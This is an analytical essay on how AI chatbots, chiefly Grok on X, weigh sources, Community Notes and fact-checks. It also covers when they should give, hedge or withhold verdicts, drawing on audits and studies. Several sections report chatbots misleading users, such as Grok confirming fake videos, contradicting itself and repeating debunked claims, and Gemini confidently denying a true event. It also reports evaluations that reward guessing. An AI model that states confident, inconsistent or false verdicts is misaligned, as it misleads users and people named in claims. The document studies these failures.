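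Besides the ranking of governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals, they found that all 13 models preferred sourced information to unsourced information. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title, or being in the same place as the subject, had only a weak effect. On X, a preference for large followings would favour the commentator over the local reporter, and could count popularity twice if the posts came from a Top search, which already uses it.

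A model's stated view of which sources are credible does not reliably predict how it weighs them. The researchers also prompted the models to judge which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. So asking Grok how it weighs a ministry against a witness would not reliably show how it weighs them in a verdict.

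These conditions were artificial, with invented sources, facts in tables, English text and no step-by-step reasoning. Models show other preferences when the outlets are real. Schuster and colleagues cite Dai and others (2025), who found that political bias strongly influenced which news articles models cited, and Khan and others (2026), who found systematic preferences even between sources of the same type.

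*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compared an ordinary system with three alternatives for handling conflicting evidence. One filtered out low-credibility sources, another weighted documents by credibility, and the third gave the model background on each outlet. Credibility information helped the models resolve conflicts, but overall accuracy remained unsatisfactory, and the background descriptions made the input much longer.

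In a smaller trial, rating sources made almost no difference. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The model had to judge the documents itself, whereas the fact-checking study supplied information about the outlets. That may be why only the fact-checking study found a clear benefit, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

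Training can help a model keep its source preferences when information is repeated. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition easily overrode these preferences, and that telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually didn't prevent this. They then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on prompts in which one table appeared twice, teaching it to match the answers an untrained copy gave when each table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. It also worked on types of source not seen in training, though only in the same artificial setting.

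### Four ways to set the weights

The simplest design is a fixed list of trusted outlets. It takes few resources and is easy to inspect, and nobody can change it by creating a thousand new accounts. It would have given no weight to the day-old website that invented Edward Crabtree. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows how to build such a list into a search by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a preset reliability for its type of source. A rumour with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, while an agency report with a similarity of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.63.

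The experiment assumed that the system could identify unreliable documents by their source type, but on X, posts by the nurse and by a liar may both carry the label "individual". The method can also pass reliability scores between documents with similar meanings, which would be risky here because a rumour and its denial are often close in meaning.

The main objection to a list is that someone has to choose it. For Grok, that would be a company whose owner has complained about Grok's use of *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters. Another company's list would have critics too. A ministry that is honest in one country may also lie routinely in another. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context, partly because lobbyists can capture institutions and because marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutions that speak over them. In the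 explosion example, a chatbot whose list included only the ministry and the agency would ignore the reporter and the video, and so put the probability of a death at 50%.

Giving more weight to accounts that have been accurate in the past avoids having to choose trusted sources by name. A simple accuracy score for an account with a short history is (correct reports + 1)/(all reports + 2). A reporter who got 38 of 40 local stories right would score 93%, while a new account with three out of three would score 80% instead of 100%. If the reporter's record justified raising her likelihood ratio from 4 to 10, the probability of a death would rise from 87% to 94%.

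But the system needs a way to determine which reports were correct, and many outlets can make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital spokesman confuses two patients and 30 outlets repeat his mistake. A score that rewards agreement with the majority would mark all 30 as right and penalise the one reporter who had spoken to the family. Using the chatbot's own past verdicts as the standard would recreate the loop described earlier. Court findings and official inquiries are better standards, but they arrive months later and cover few claims. An account can also earn a good score on easy facts, such as election dates, and then use it to spread one important lie.

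Another option is to give weight to a claim when sources from opposing political camps agree on it, much as Community Notes requires agreement between raters who usually differ. This prevents any single faction from deciding what counts as reliable. Agreement is most informative when it goes against one side's interest. If a pro-government newspaper would report a death 30% of the time when someone had died and 1% of the time when no one had, its report would have a likelihood ratio of 30, far above the agency's 8.

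Agreement between opposing political camps is an unreliable test because a true claim may embarrass one camp for weeks, and many claims have no opposing camps. If the government's supporters deny the deaths and its opponents assert them, a system that waits for agreement stays at 20% without using the hospital's statement. Both camps can also agree because they read the same mistaken agency report. A designer would also need to define the camps for each country, since a division that makes sense in American politics is of little use for judging claims about a strike in Bangladesh.

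The last design sets no weights in advance and lets the model judge each post by its content. It works best for firsthand posts that appear before press reports. A worker might post a photograph from inside the damaged control room an hour before the agency reports anything. He isn't on a list, has no track record and represents no political camp, but he may be the best source on what happened there. If the photograph matches the building's known layout and hasn't appeared before, the chatbot should take it seriously.

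The objection to leaving out preset weights is that the model still weights sources according to its training and prompt. It may, for example, give more weight to accounts with large followings or to repeated claims. Nobody can inspect these weights directly, the model's own account of them may be wrong, and one edit to the prompt can change them. Preset weights can be just as mistaken, but critics can at least see them.

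A combination seems better than any of the four alone. A published list could supply a starting ratio for each type of source and claim, and a long enough record could raise or lower it. The content of a post could override both, but only if the chatbot has checked a specific detail, such as the control room in the photograph. Until then, the chatbot might cap the ratio for the worker's post at 3, which is high enough to prompt a closer look but too low to decide the verdict.

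## Using Community Notes and professional fact-checks as evidence

A Community Note or a professional fact-check can save a chatbot much of this weighing, because someone has already examined the claim. But it helps only if it exists when the user asks and contains evidence the chatbot doesn't already have.

### The airport video of June 2025

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out those about the conflict, which left nearly 130,000. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, such as whether a video was old or AI-generated.

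One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, had more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it insisted it was real and dared others to check with Grok. When the poster tagged Grok, it called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking. Users tagged Grok 353 times about the video, and it answered 312 times.

Grok's answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some blamed the damage on a missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired at the airport on 4 May. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some of these described signs that weren't in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. The figure was 34% when DFRLab included answers that accepted the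 damage but named another airport.

The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2.39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2.40 p.m. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but some later answers still said the footage appeared to be real.

The timing is good evidence that Grok could read the note and that the note caused the citations. At the earlier error rate, Grok would have accepted that an airport had been hit in about 23 of those 67 answers, so the note may have prevented around twenty errors. But an answer that cites a note will nearly always agree with it, so a fair comparison would include all the answers before and after the note. DFRLab gives no error rate for all the answers after it.

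The thread also grew longer that afternoon, reporters had more time to establish that the airport was intact, and users who had seen the note may have worded their questions differently. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement was due to the note, and a single video is a weak basis for predicting the effect of notes on other posts.

A note under a post is more likely than a news report to address the particular picture or claim in it. Grok told several users that a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, appeared to be real, citing accurate CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of Iranian strikes. Those reports established that Iran had attacked the city but did not mention the video.

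Grok also described an account named "Daily Iran Military" as official in one answer and unofficial in another. It was more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it said it couldn't verify the rumour.

### How X selects notes, and why it takes time

The writer of a note marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and explains why. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It uses a method called matrix factorisation, which in simplified form treats each rating as

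rating = baseline + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The baseline covers how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The software estimates viewpoints and slants from ratings alone, with no questions about politics. In practice, someone with a negative viewpoint usually rates as left-leaning people do, and someone with a positive viewpoint usually rates as right-leaning people do.

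Suppose the baseline is 0.4 for everyone and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. One note about the bridge gets an average rating of 1.0 from the −1 group and 0.2 from the +1 group. The equation gives it a slant of −0.4 and a score of 0.2. Another note gets 0.9 from both groups, so it has no slant and a score of 0.5. If 90 of the first note's 100 ratings come from the −1 group, its simple average is 0.92, slightly above the second note's, but its score is still 0.2. X displays a note when its score passes a threshold, so the second note has a much better chance of being displayed.

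The software also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most. If this pull had the weight of ten ratings (an invented figure), the second note would score about 0.17 after five ratings and 0.42 after fifty. A good note may therefore score low until more people rate it, even if everyone so far has liked it.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) measured these delays by sampling 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and matching the posts users had asked about with Community Notes data. Where notes existed, the first one came a median of 10 hours after the post, and the first one rated helpful came after 21 hours. Grok typically answered within three minutes of a request. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note became visible.

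X can also stop displaying a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes one that disputed a story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. Raters found it helpful after about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Requiring agreement among raters may make it easier for one faction to block a note. If a chatbot detects that a note has disappeared, it should therefore recheck the note's sources before changing its verdict.

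The display threshold also allows a better test of how notes affect Grok's answers. X publishes the notes, their ratings and the scoring software, so a researcher could compare posts whose notes barely passed the threshold with posts whose notes barely missed it. The two groups should otherwise be similar. If Grok's answers improved only in the first group, displaying the note would be the likely cause.

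### How often a note exists when someone asks

Wack and Warren found few displayed notes in the sample of queried posts from January and February 2026. The table shows how many of the 29,294 posts had a note at each stage.

| Notes on queried posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No note of any kind | 24,729 | 84.4% |
| At least one note written | 4,565 | 15.6% |
| First note written before the first request to Grok | about 2,080 | 7.1% |
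| A note on display when the researchers checked | 968 | 3.3% |
| That note on display before the first request to Grok | 55 | 0.2% |

Of the queried posts that had a note, 45.5% had one written before the first request to Grok. That figure overstates how timely notes were, because most were never displayed. Only about one queried post in 530 had a displayed note when the first person asked, not counting notes that later lost their status. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. People who asked later, as many did about the airport video, were more likely to get an answer that could draw on a note.

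Bobek and colleagues found similarly low coverage in 2025. About 10% of the posts that users had asked Grok to verify got a note, and 2.2% got a helpful one. The number of requests a post drew wasn't clearly related to whether it later got a helpful note, so questions to Grok don't seem to alert the contributors who write notes. X could change this by showing them which posts people are asking about.

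Wack and Warren's figures also suggest roughly how much weight to give a note. X eventually displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had judged false and 1.6% of those it had judged true. If those verdicts were right, a displayed note would raise the probability that a post is false from 50% to 81% (a likelihood ratio of about 4.4), while a missing note would lower it only to 49% (a ratio of 0.95). Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard, but these figures support the general advice to ignore a missing note.

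A displayed note can also be accurate even when the post is true. Among notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4% dealt with context, framing, outdated information or minor details rather than the central claim. For example, contributors might add a note under a photograph of the bridge explaining that the town closed it for repairs last year, but that doesn't settle whether it fell this morning.

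X's rules also make displayed notes one-sided. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming queried posts, but X displayed none of them because it doesn't allow "not misleading" notes to appear publicly. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called posts misleading (60.6% vs. 50.0%). A chatbot that reads only displayed notes therefore can't find one that confirms a true post, though it can find notes that object to it.

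Reading notes that X hasn't displayed would give the chatbot material on many more posts, including some true ones, but it would also remove the protection that ratings provide. In the "No Kings" case, Grok apparently relied on a proposed note that was wrong, and That's Nonsense suggested at the time that Grok may be too dependent on Community Notes. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to follow the links in a proposed note but give the note's conclusion no weight. This rule would probably have prevented the "No Kings" error, because the note's links didn't support its claim.

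### Whether published fact-checks help

Grok can find professional fact-checks quickly, as it did in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, counted Grok's references to the site. References rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April there were 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war.

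Many of the references concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 160 children and five staff members. Some posts claimed that videos of the scene came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. The fact-check countered a false claim about real footage, which a Community Note displayed on the original video could not have done.

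ASL19 counted mentions and did not measure how many of the answers were correct. DFRLab found nearly 130,000 posts by Grok in four days about the June 2025 conflict, so the 560 references ASL19 counted in 40 days probably reached only a small fraction of the people who asked.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after writing about them, and got misinformation in both cases. Publishing a fact-check therefore doesn't guarantee that chatbots will stop repeating a claim.

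A chatbot may fail because its search missed the fact-check article or because it found the article and didn't follow it. A tester can tell these apart by pasting the article into the question. If the error disappears, the search was probably at fault. Sometimes the fact-checker's own website keeps the chatbot from reaching the article. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

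### What the PolitiFact test measured

The strongest result in favour of fact-checks comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the study that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center described. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given a claim, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the predictions using macro F1.

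To calculate it, they first need an F1 score for each rating. Suppose PolitiFact rated 100 claims "False", and a model gave that rating to 80 claims, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "False" ratings that were right, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of PolitiFact's "False" ratings that it found, is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/1.35 ≈ 0.67.

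Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one, and a model can't score well by always choosing the most common rating. If 30% of the claims were "False" and a model rated every claim "False", it would be right 30% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.08.

Without outside information, the models' macro F1 scores were roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reasoned before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's models often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. The best setup raised macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.90, and the average improvement across models was 233%.

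The low scores understate how well the models can tell whether a post is true, because a model that chose "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" got no credit, just like a model that chose "True". A score of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that the model accepted most false claims.

The high scores are even less informative about new rumours, because the model mainly had to find PolitiFact's own summary of the claim and turn it into a rating. That is similar to checking old hoaxes and videos that people repost on X after someone has debunked them. But in the first hour after a bridge is said to have collapsed, no fact-check exists, and the closest match in the database may concern another bridge. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center also cautioned that models could do worse on breaking news. To find out how much worse, the researchers could remove each claim's own article from the database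 and run the test again.

A database of fact-checks also contains little about true posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 verdicts by 39 professional organisations and found that only 8% rated a claim true, while Grok judged about half of the posts it was asked about to be true. It is reasonable for fact-checkers with few staff to focus on false claims, since a false claim usually does more harm than an unconfirmed true one. But a chatbot that searches such a database for a true claim will often find only debunkings of similar false ones, and may wrongly apply one of them.

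### AI systems that write the notes

X has let outside developers' AI accounts propose Community Notes since September 2025. By March 2026, 27 accounts had enrolled, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight bots were writing half of the notes, Indicator reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator objected that a few hobbyists and researchers now had much of the power that X had promised its users. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

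In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a Community Note on a flagged post and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). If Grok later uses such a note as evidence, it is retrieving its own writing, though human contributors have rated it.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and published its design. Once enough users had flagged a post as possibly misleading, the system worked as follows:

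1. **Collect the context.** The system gathered the post's text, its time, any images or video stills, and any post it quoted or answered.
2. **Search.** Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence.
3. **Decide whether to write.** Another model, GPT-5-mini, rejected 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence.
4. **Write and check.** GPT-5-mini wrote the note from Grok's research. Software then checked its links, length and tone before submitting it.

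The AI system didn't look at existing notes, so it couldn't copy them directly. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters of all political leanings judged the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes, by about ten percentage points among politically central raters.

X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, 13.1% against 18.0%. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker used only ratings by people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Speed may improve as the scheme develops, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers already make notes faster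 and increase the number that X displays.

These results measure what raters found helpful, and a note they found helpful can still be wrong. Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes had good sources and neutral language. But when they criticised a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether a person or the AI had written it. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, such as the airport video. It also sometimes corrected jokes, and raters were more likely to say its notes weren't needed.

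### When a note counts as independent evidence

Suppose Grok searches X about the bridge and finds one resident's post saying it is open. An AI writer uses the post to draft a note, raters approve it, and X displays it. An hour later, a user asks Grok whether the bridge has fallen. Grok finds both the note and the resident's post, but it still has only one witness. The raters may have checked the resident's account or driven past the bridge, or they may have approved the note because it was clear and polite, and their ratings don't show which.

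A note adds independent evidence if it leads to a source that the chatbot hasn't already counted. If the AI writer had also found a photograph from the county's road department, that would count. The chatbot should open the photograph, check that it shows the right bridge on the right day, and weigh it like any other. The same applies to sources cited in a professional fact-check. Fact-checkers also often produce new evidence, as Factnameh did when it traced the footage from Minab. The chatbot should weigh this original work separately, whether it appears in an article or a note.

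Two AI note writers may also miss the same correction if both rely on Grok's search and the correction ranks low in the results. Grok may then miss it again when it answers the user. Agreement between such notes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated separately.

X labels notes by AI writers, so a chatbot can take this into account, but the label doesn't identify every note that depends on a chatbot. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's own pages on X, compared with 0.4% of the AI notes. A chatbot can recognise and ignore those links, but it can't tell when a contributor has rewritten Grok's answer without linking to it.

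## Deciding when to give a verdict, hedge or withhold one

After weighing its evidence, the chatbot might estimate a 69% probability that the bridge has fallen. It can then call the claim true or withhold a verdict. Withholding can mean staying silent, replying only that it can't verify the claim, or writing a hedge, which states what is known and what isn't. Whether 69% justifies a verdict depends on the benefit of a correct verdict and the harm of a wrong one.

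### A threshold for answering

Let *b* be the benefit of a right verdict, *c* the cost of a wrong one and *h* the cost of withholding, all in the same units. If *p* is the probability that the verdict is right, answering has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)c, and withholding has a value of −h. Answering is better when

pb − (1 − p)c > −h, which rearranges to p > (c − h)/(b + c).

Suppose a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so b = 1 and c = 4. If withholding does no harm, h = 0 and the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. If withholding does as much harm as a right verdict does good, h = 1 and the threshold is 3/5 = 0.6. If the probability that the bridge has fallen is 69%, the chatbot should withhold a verdict in the first case and say that the bridge has fallen in the second.

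| Cost of a wrong verdict (b = 1) | Threshold if h = 0 | Threshold if h = 0.5 | Threshold if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The chatbot can always choose the more likely of "true" and "false", so *p*, the probability that its verdict is correct, is never below 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5 or less, it should always answer. Anyone who wants a verdict on every post is in effect assuming that wrong verdicts do little harm or that withholding a verdict does a lot.

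The two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. If Grok wrongly says that the bridge has fallen, some drivers take a longer route. If it wrongly says that the bridge is standing, someone may drive onto it. With a penalty of 4 for the first error and 19 for the second, and h = 0, Grok needs 80% confidence to confirm the collapse and 95% to deny it, so it should not call the claim false when the probability of a collapse is 10%.

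A good hedge raises the threshold for giving a verdict because it makes withholding one more attractive. If a hedge gives readers half the benefit of a right verdict, *h* is −0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A chatbot that can only say "I can't verify this" when it withholds a verdict has more reason to risk a wrong one.

The chatbot can also wait. Suppose that in an hour it could give a verdict with a 95% chance of being right, but the delay would reduce the verdict's value by 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.25. Answering now is worth that much only if *p* is at least 0.85, so at 0.82 the chatbot should wait, even though 0.82 is above the simple threshold of 0.8. Waiting helps only if the later answer reaches the person who asked.

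### Public answers and shared errors

A public answer calls for a higher threshold because, as the audience grows, the harm from an error tends to grow faster than the benefit of being right. A large audience isn't in itself a reason for more caution, since the threshold stays the same if twice as many people read the reply and *b*, *c* and *h* all double.

After the county confirms that the bridge is down, an old reply saying that it is open can still mislead anyone who finds it or sees a screenshot, while a correct old reply adds little. A wrong verdict can also harm people outside the conversation, such as a man Grok falsely names as a gunman. If publicity doubles the benefit of a correct verdict to 2 and triples the harm from a wrong one to 12, the threshold for giving a verdict rises from 0.8 to 12/14 ≈ 0.86.

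Popular posts raise another problem, because many people ask about the same claim. If 300 people ask about the bridge, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 30 answers will be wrong and the other 270 or so will contradict them in the same thread. But if every answer depends on the same false post, there is a 10% chance that all 300 are wrong and a 90% chance that none is.

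If 300 people ask about the same claim and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 30 whether the chatbot judges the claim once or separately for each request. But 300 matching errors probably do more than ten times the harm of 30 scattered ones, because nothing in the thread contradicts them and readers may take the agreement for confirmation. The chatbot should therefore decide once for each claim, not once for each request, and put more work into that decision when many people are asking.

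### Where the probability could come from

The rule works only if the chatbot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 verdicts it rates as 80% likely turn out to be right. If it reports 90% confidence in verdicts that are right only 65% of the time, those verdicts will pass an 80% threshold when the chatbot should have withheld them.

The easiest source is the model's stated confidence, but there is reason to distrust it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, cites OpenAI researchers who argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one sets both *c* and *h* to zero, which makes the threshold zero too. A model trained to do well on such tests therefore learns to answer no matter how unsure it is.

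In that study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters tested four assistants in 2025, not including Grok, and found confident errors in all of them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini denied that they had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent about nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

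A model's stated confidence can still help identify claims it couldn't resolve. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check the posts behind 600 requests and rate its own confidence. It reported low confidence 71 times, and 70 of those cases were among the 73 claims it left unresolved. It reported high confidence 415 times, but nobody compared those judgments with established facts. They could be right 95% of the time or 75%, a difference that matters for a threshold of 0.8.

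A model may also express doubt and still answer wrongly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives results by model for the test in which Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to news questions. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged the fewest of these three, 59%, yet answered 70% correctly because its search often found the right facts. Using these warnings to measure confidence would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

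The system could also run the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. If each of two runs has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 64/68, or about 94%. But if both runs read the same posts and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%.

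Disagreement between runs is a good warning that a verdict may be wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is right, because Grok sometimes repeats its errors. In Wack and Warren's sample, 233 posts received at least one "true" and one "false" verdict. At most 4,530 posts had more than one clear verdict, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of them, though new evidence may have justified some of these changes. Full Fact found errors that persisted when it asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok called both real, and did so again after Full Fact had published its debunkings.

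The third source is the number of independent origins behind the claim, combined through likelihood ratios as in the bridge and explosion examples. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. A model's own confidence is least reliable for popular rumours, because repetition alone can raise it. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots failed to debunk false claims 40% of the time in June 2025, and blamed virality and repetition that drowned out reliable information before reporters had caught up.

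A hidden common source makes the count of origins too high, and the likelihood ratios are only estimates. In the explosion example, the probability of a death fell from 87% to 62% when the agency turned out to have taken its story from the local reporter. That drop would change a verdict into a hedge if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 60%. A single origin can be enough for a verdict, for example when the county announces that it has closed its own bridge.

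These results show when each measure fails, but not how likely a verdict is to be right for a given set of measurements. A company could estimate that from its own records. Suppose it has 200 past cases where five runs agreed and the claim had at least two origins, and the verdict was right in 178 of them (89%). In another 200 cases, five runs agreed but the claim had only one origin, and the verdict was right in 142 (71%). If the chatbot needed at least an 80% chance of being right to give a verdict, it would give one for claims like those in the first group and hedge on claims like those in the second. If the company has too few records for this comparison, letting any one of the three measures block a verdict is safer than averaging them.

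### How often Grok commits itself

Grok answered 24,439 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026. It judged 40.0% of these true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%.

The 2.1% figure probably understates how often Grok withholds a verdict. The category included answers in which Grok said it couldn't verify the claim, but the model that sorted the answers seems to have missed some of them. Of 100 answers that two human coders also sorted, the model put one in this category, while the coders put seven and six there. The coders classed fewer answers as mixed than the model did. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but the true share could easily be several times 2.1%.

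The mixed answers are hard to interpret because the category includes both firm judgments that a post is partly right ("The bridge is closed, but it hasn't fallen") and answers that may mean only that Grok found too little evidence ("Some reports suggest damage"). Perplexity could resolve 167 of 200 mixed cases, and it judged the central claim accurate in 100 of them. If Perplexity was right, many of the mixed answers left readers unsure about something true.

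It is unclear whether Grok's clear verdicts are reliable enough to justify giving so many. Among the claims it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If agreement meant accuracy, Grok would be close to the 0.8 threshold, but two language models can make the same mistake. Wack and Warren also report a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. That comparison included a third category, "uncertain", which makes agreement harder. The fact-checkers' disagreement also suggests that even experts would dispute the verdict on many posts.

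Speed may be part of the problem, because a chatbot that answers in about a minute has time to search but not to wait for a county engineer to respond. The median answer in the sample arrived 59 seconds after the request, and half of all answers took between 45 and 75 seconds.

### The general and the April Fool's joke

On 13 June 2025, an X user claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. The user had posted the same claim earlier as an April Fools' joke, but this time the post drew more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify the claim.

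Grok's answers about the AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, from the same few days, were far from consistent. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted in 31% of them that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. If Grok had silently answered each request five times, and each run had independently had this 31% chance, the five answers would have disagreed about the damage about 84% of the time. A rule that blocks a verdict when runs disagree would therefore have stopped most of the false confirmations, but it would not have blocked the Qaani answers.

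Withholding a verdict on the Qaani rumour was much better than confirming it, but Grok could have done more. The same account had posted the story as a joke in April, which was strong evidence that the author had made the claim up. Without the post as evidence, we are left with the prior probability that a senior Iranian general is an Israeli agent. If that is 1%, a verdict of "false" has a 99% chance of being right, which clears every threshold in the table. At the least, Grok could have mentioned the joke, which would have been far more informative than saying "cannot be verified".

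### Chatbots decline less often than they did

In August 2024, leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false claims in the news. A year later, that figure had fallen to 0%, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim had risen from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events.

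The headline omits that correct answers also became more common. If every answer that didn't repeat the false claim debunked it, debunkings rose from 51% to 65%. In net terms, the 31 points of non-answers became 14 points of debunkings and 17 points of false claims, so the additional answers were right only about 45% of the time, which is too low for any useful threshold. With b = 1 and h = 0, the change was an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.8. With h = 1, that limit rises to about 2.6.

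This calculation treats the two audits as comparable, although the false claims in the news had changed between them. Results can also change a lot in one month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 20% false claims, 5% non-responses and 75% debunkings for the month before the 35% figure. The long-term fall in refusals looks solid, but the rise in false claims is less certain than comparing the two Augusts suggests.

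Assistants also rarely declined to answer in the BBC and EBU study. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. The products also differed, because the earlier test used some paid versions and the later one used free versions. A BBC journalist complained that one answer should have been "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

The way an audit scores answers can discourage chatbots from withholding a verdict. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* classes a reply such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response, and its "fail rate" adds non-responses to false claims. All the claims in the audit are provably false, so withholding a verdict never improves a chatbot's score. That is fair for a hoax that reporters have already exposed, but it would penalise the right answer to a rumour ten minutes old. A company that trained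 its chatbot to score well on such an audit would get one that rarely withholds a verdict.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the false-claim rate was still above 28% in January 2026. The May edition tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, on ten false claims. The public summaries of both editions give no non-response rate, so they don't show whether chatbots have started refusing to answer again.

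NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Many of the stories were weeks or months old when the chatbots were tested, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots handle old propaganda than of how they handle a rumour in its first hour.

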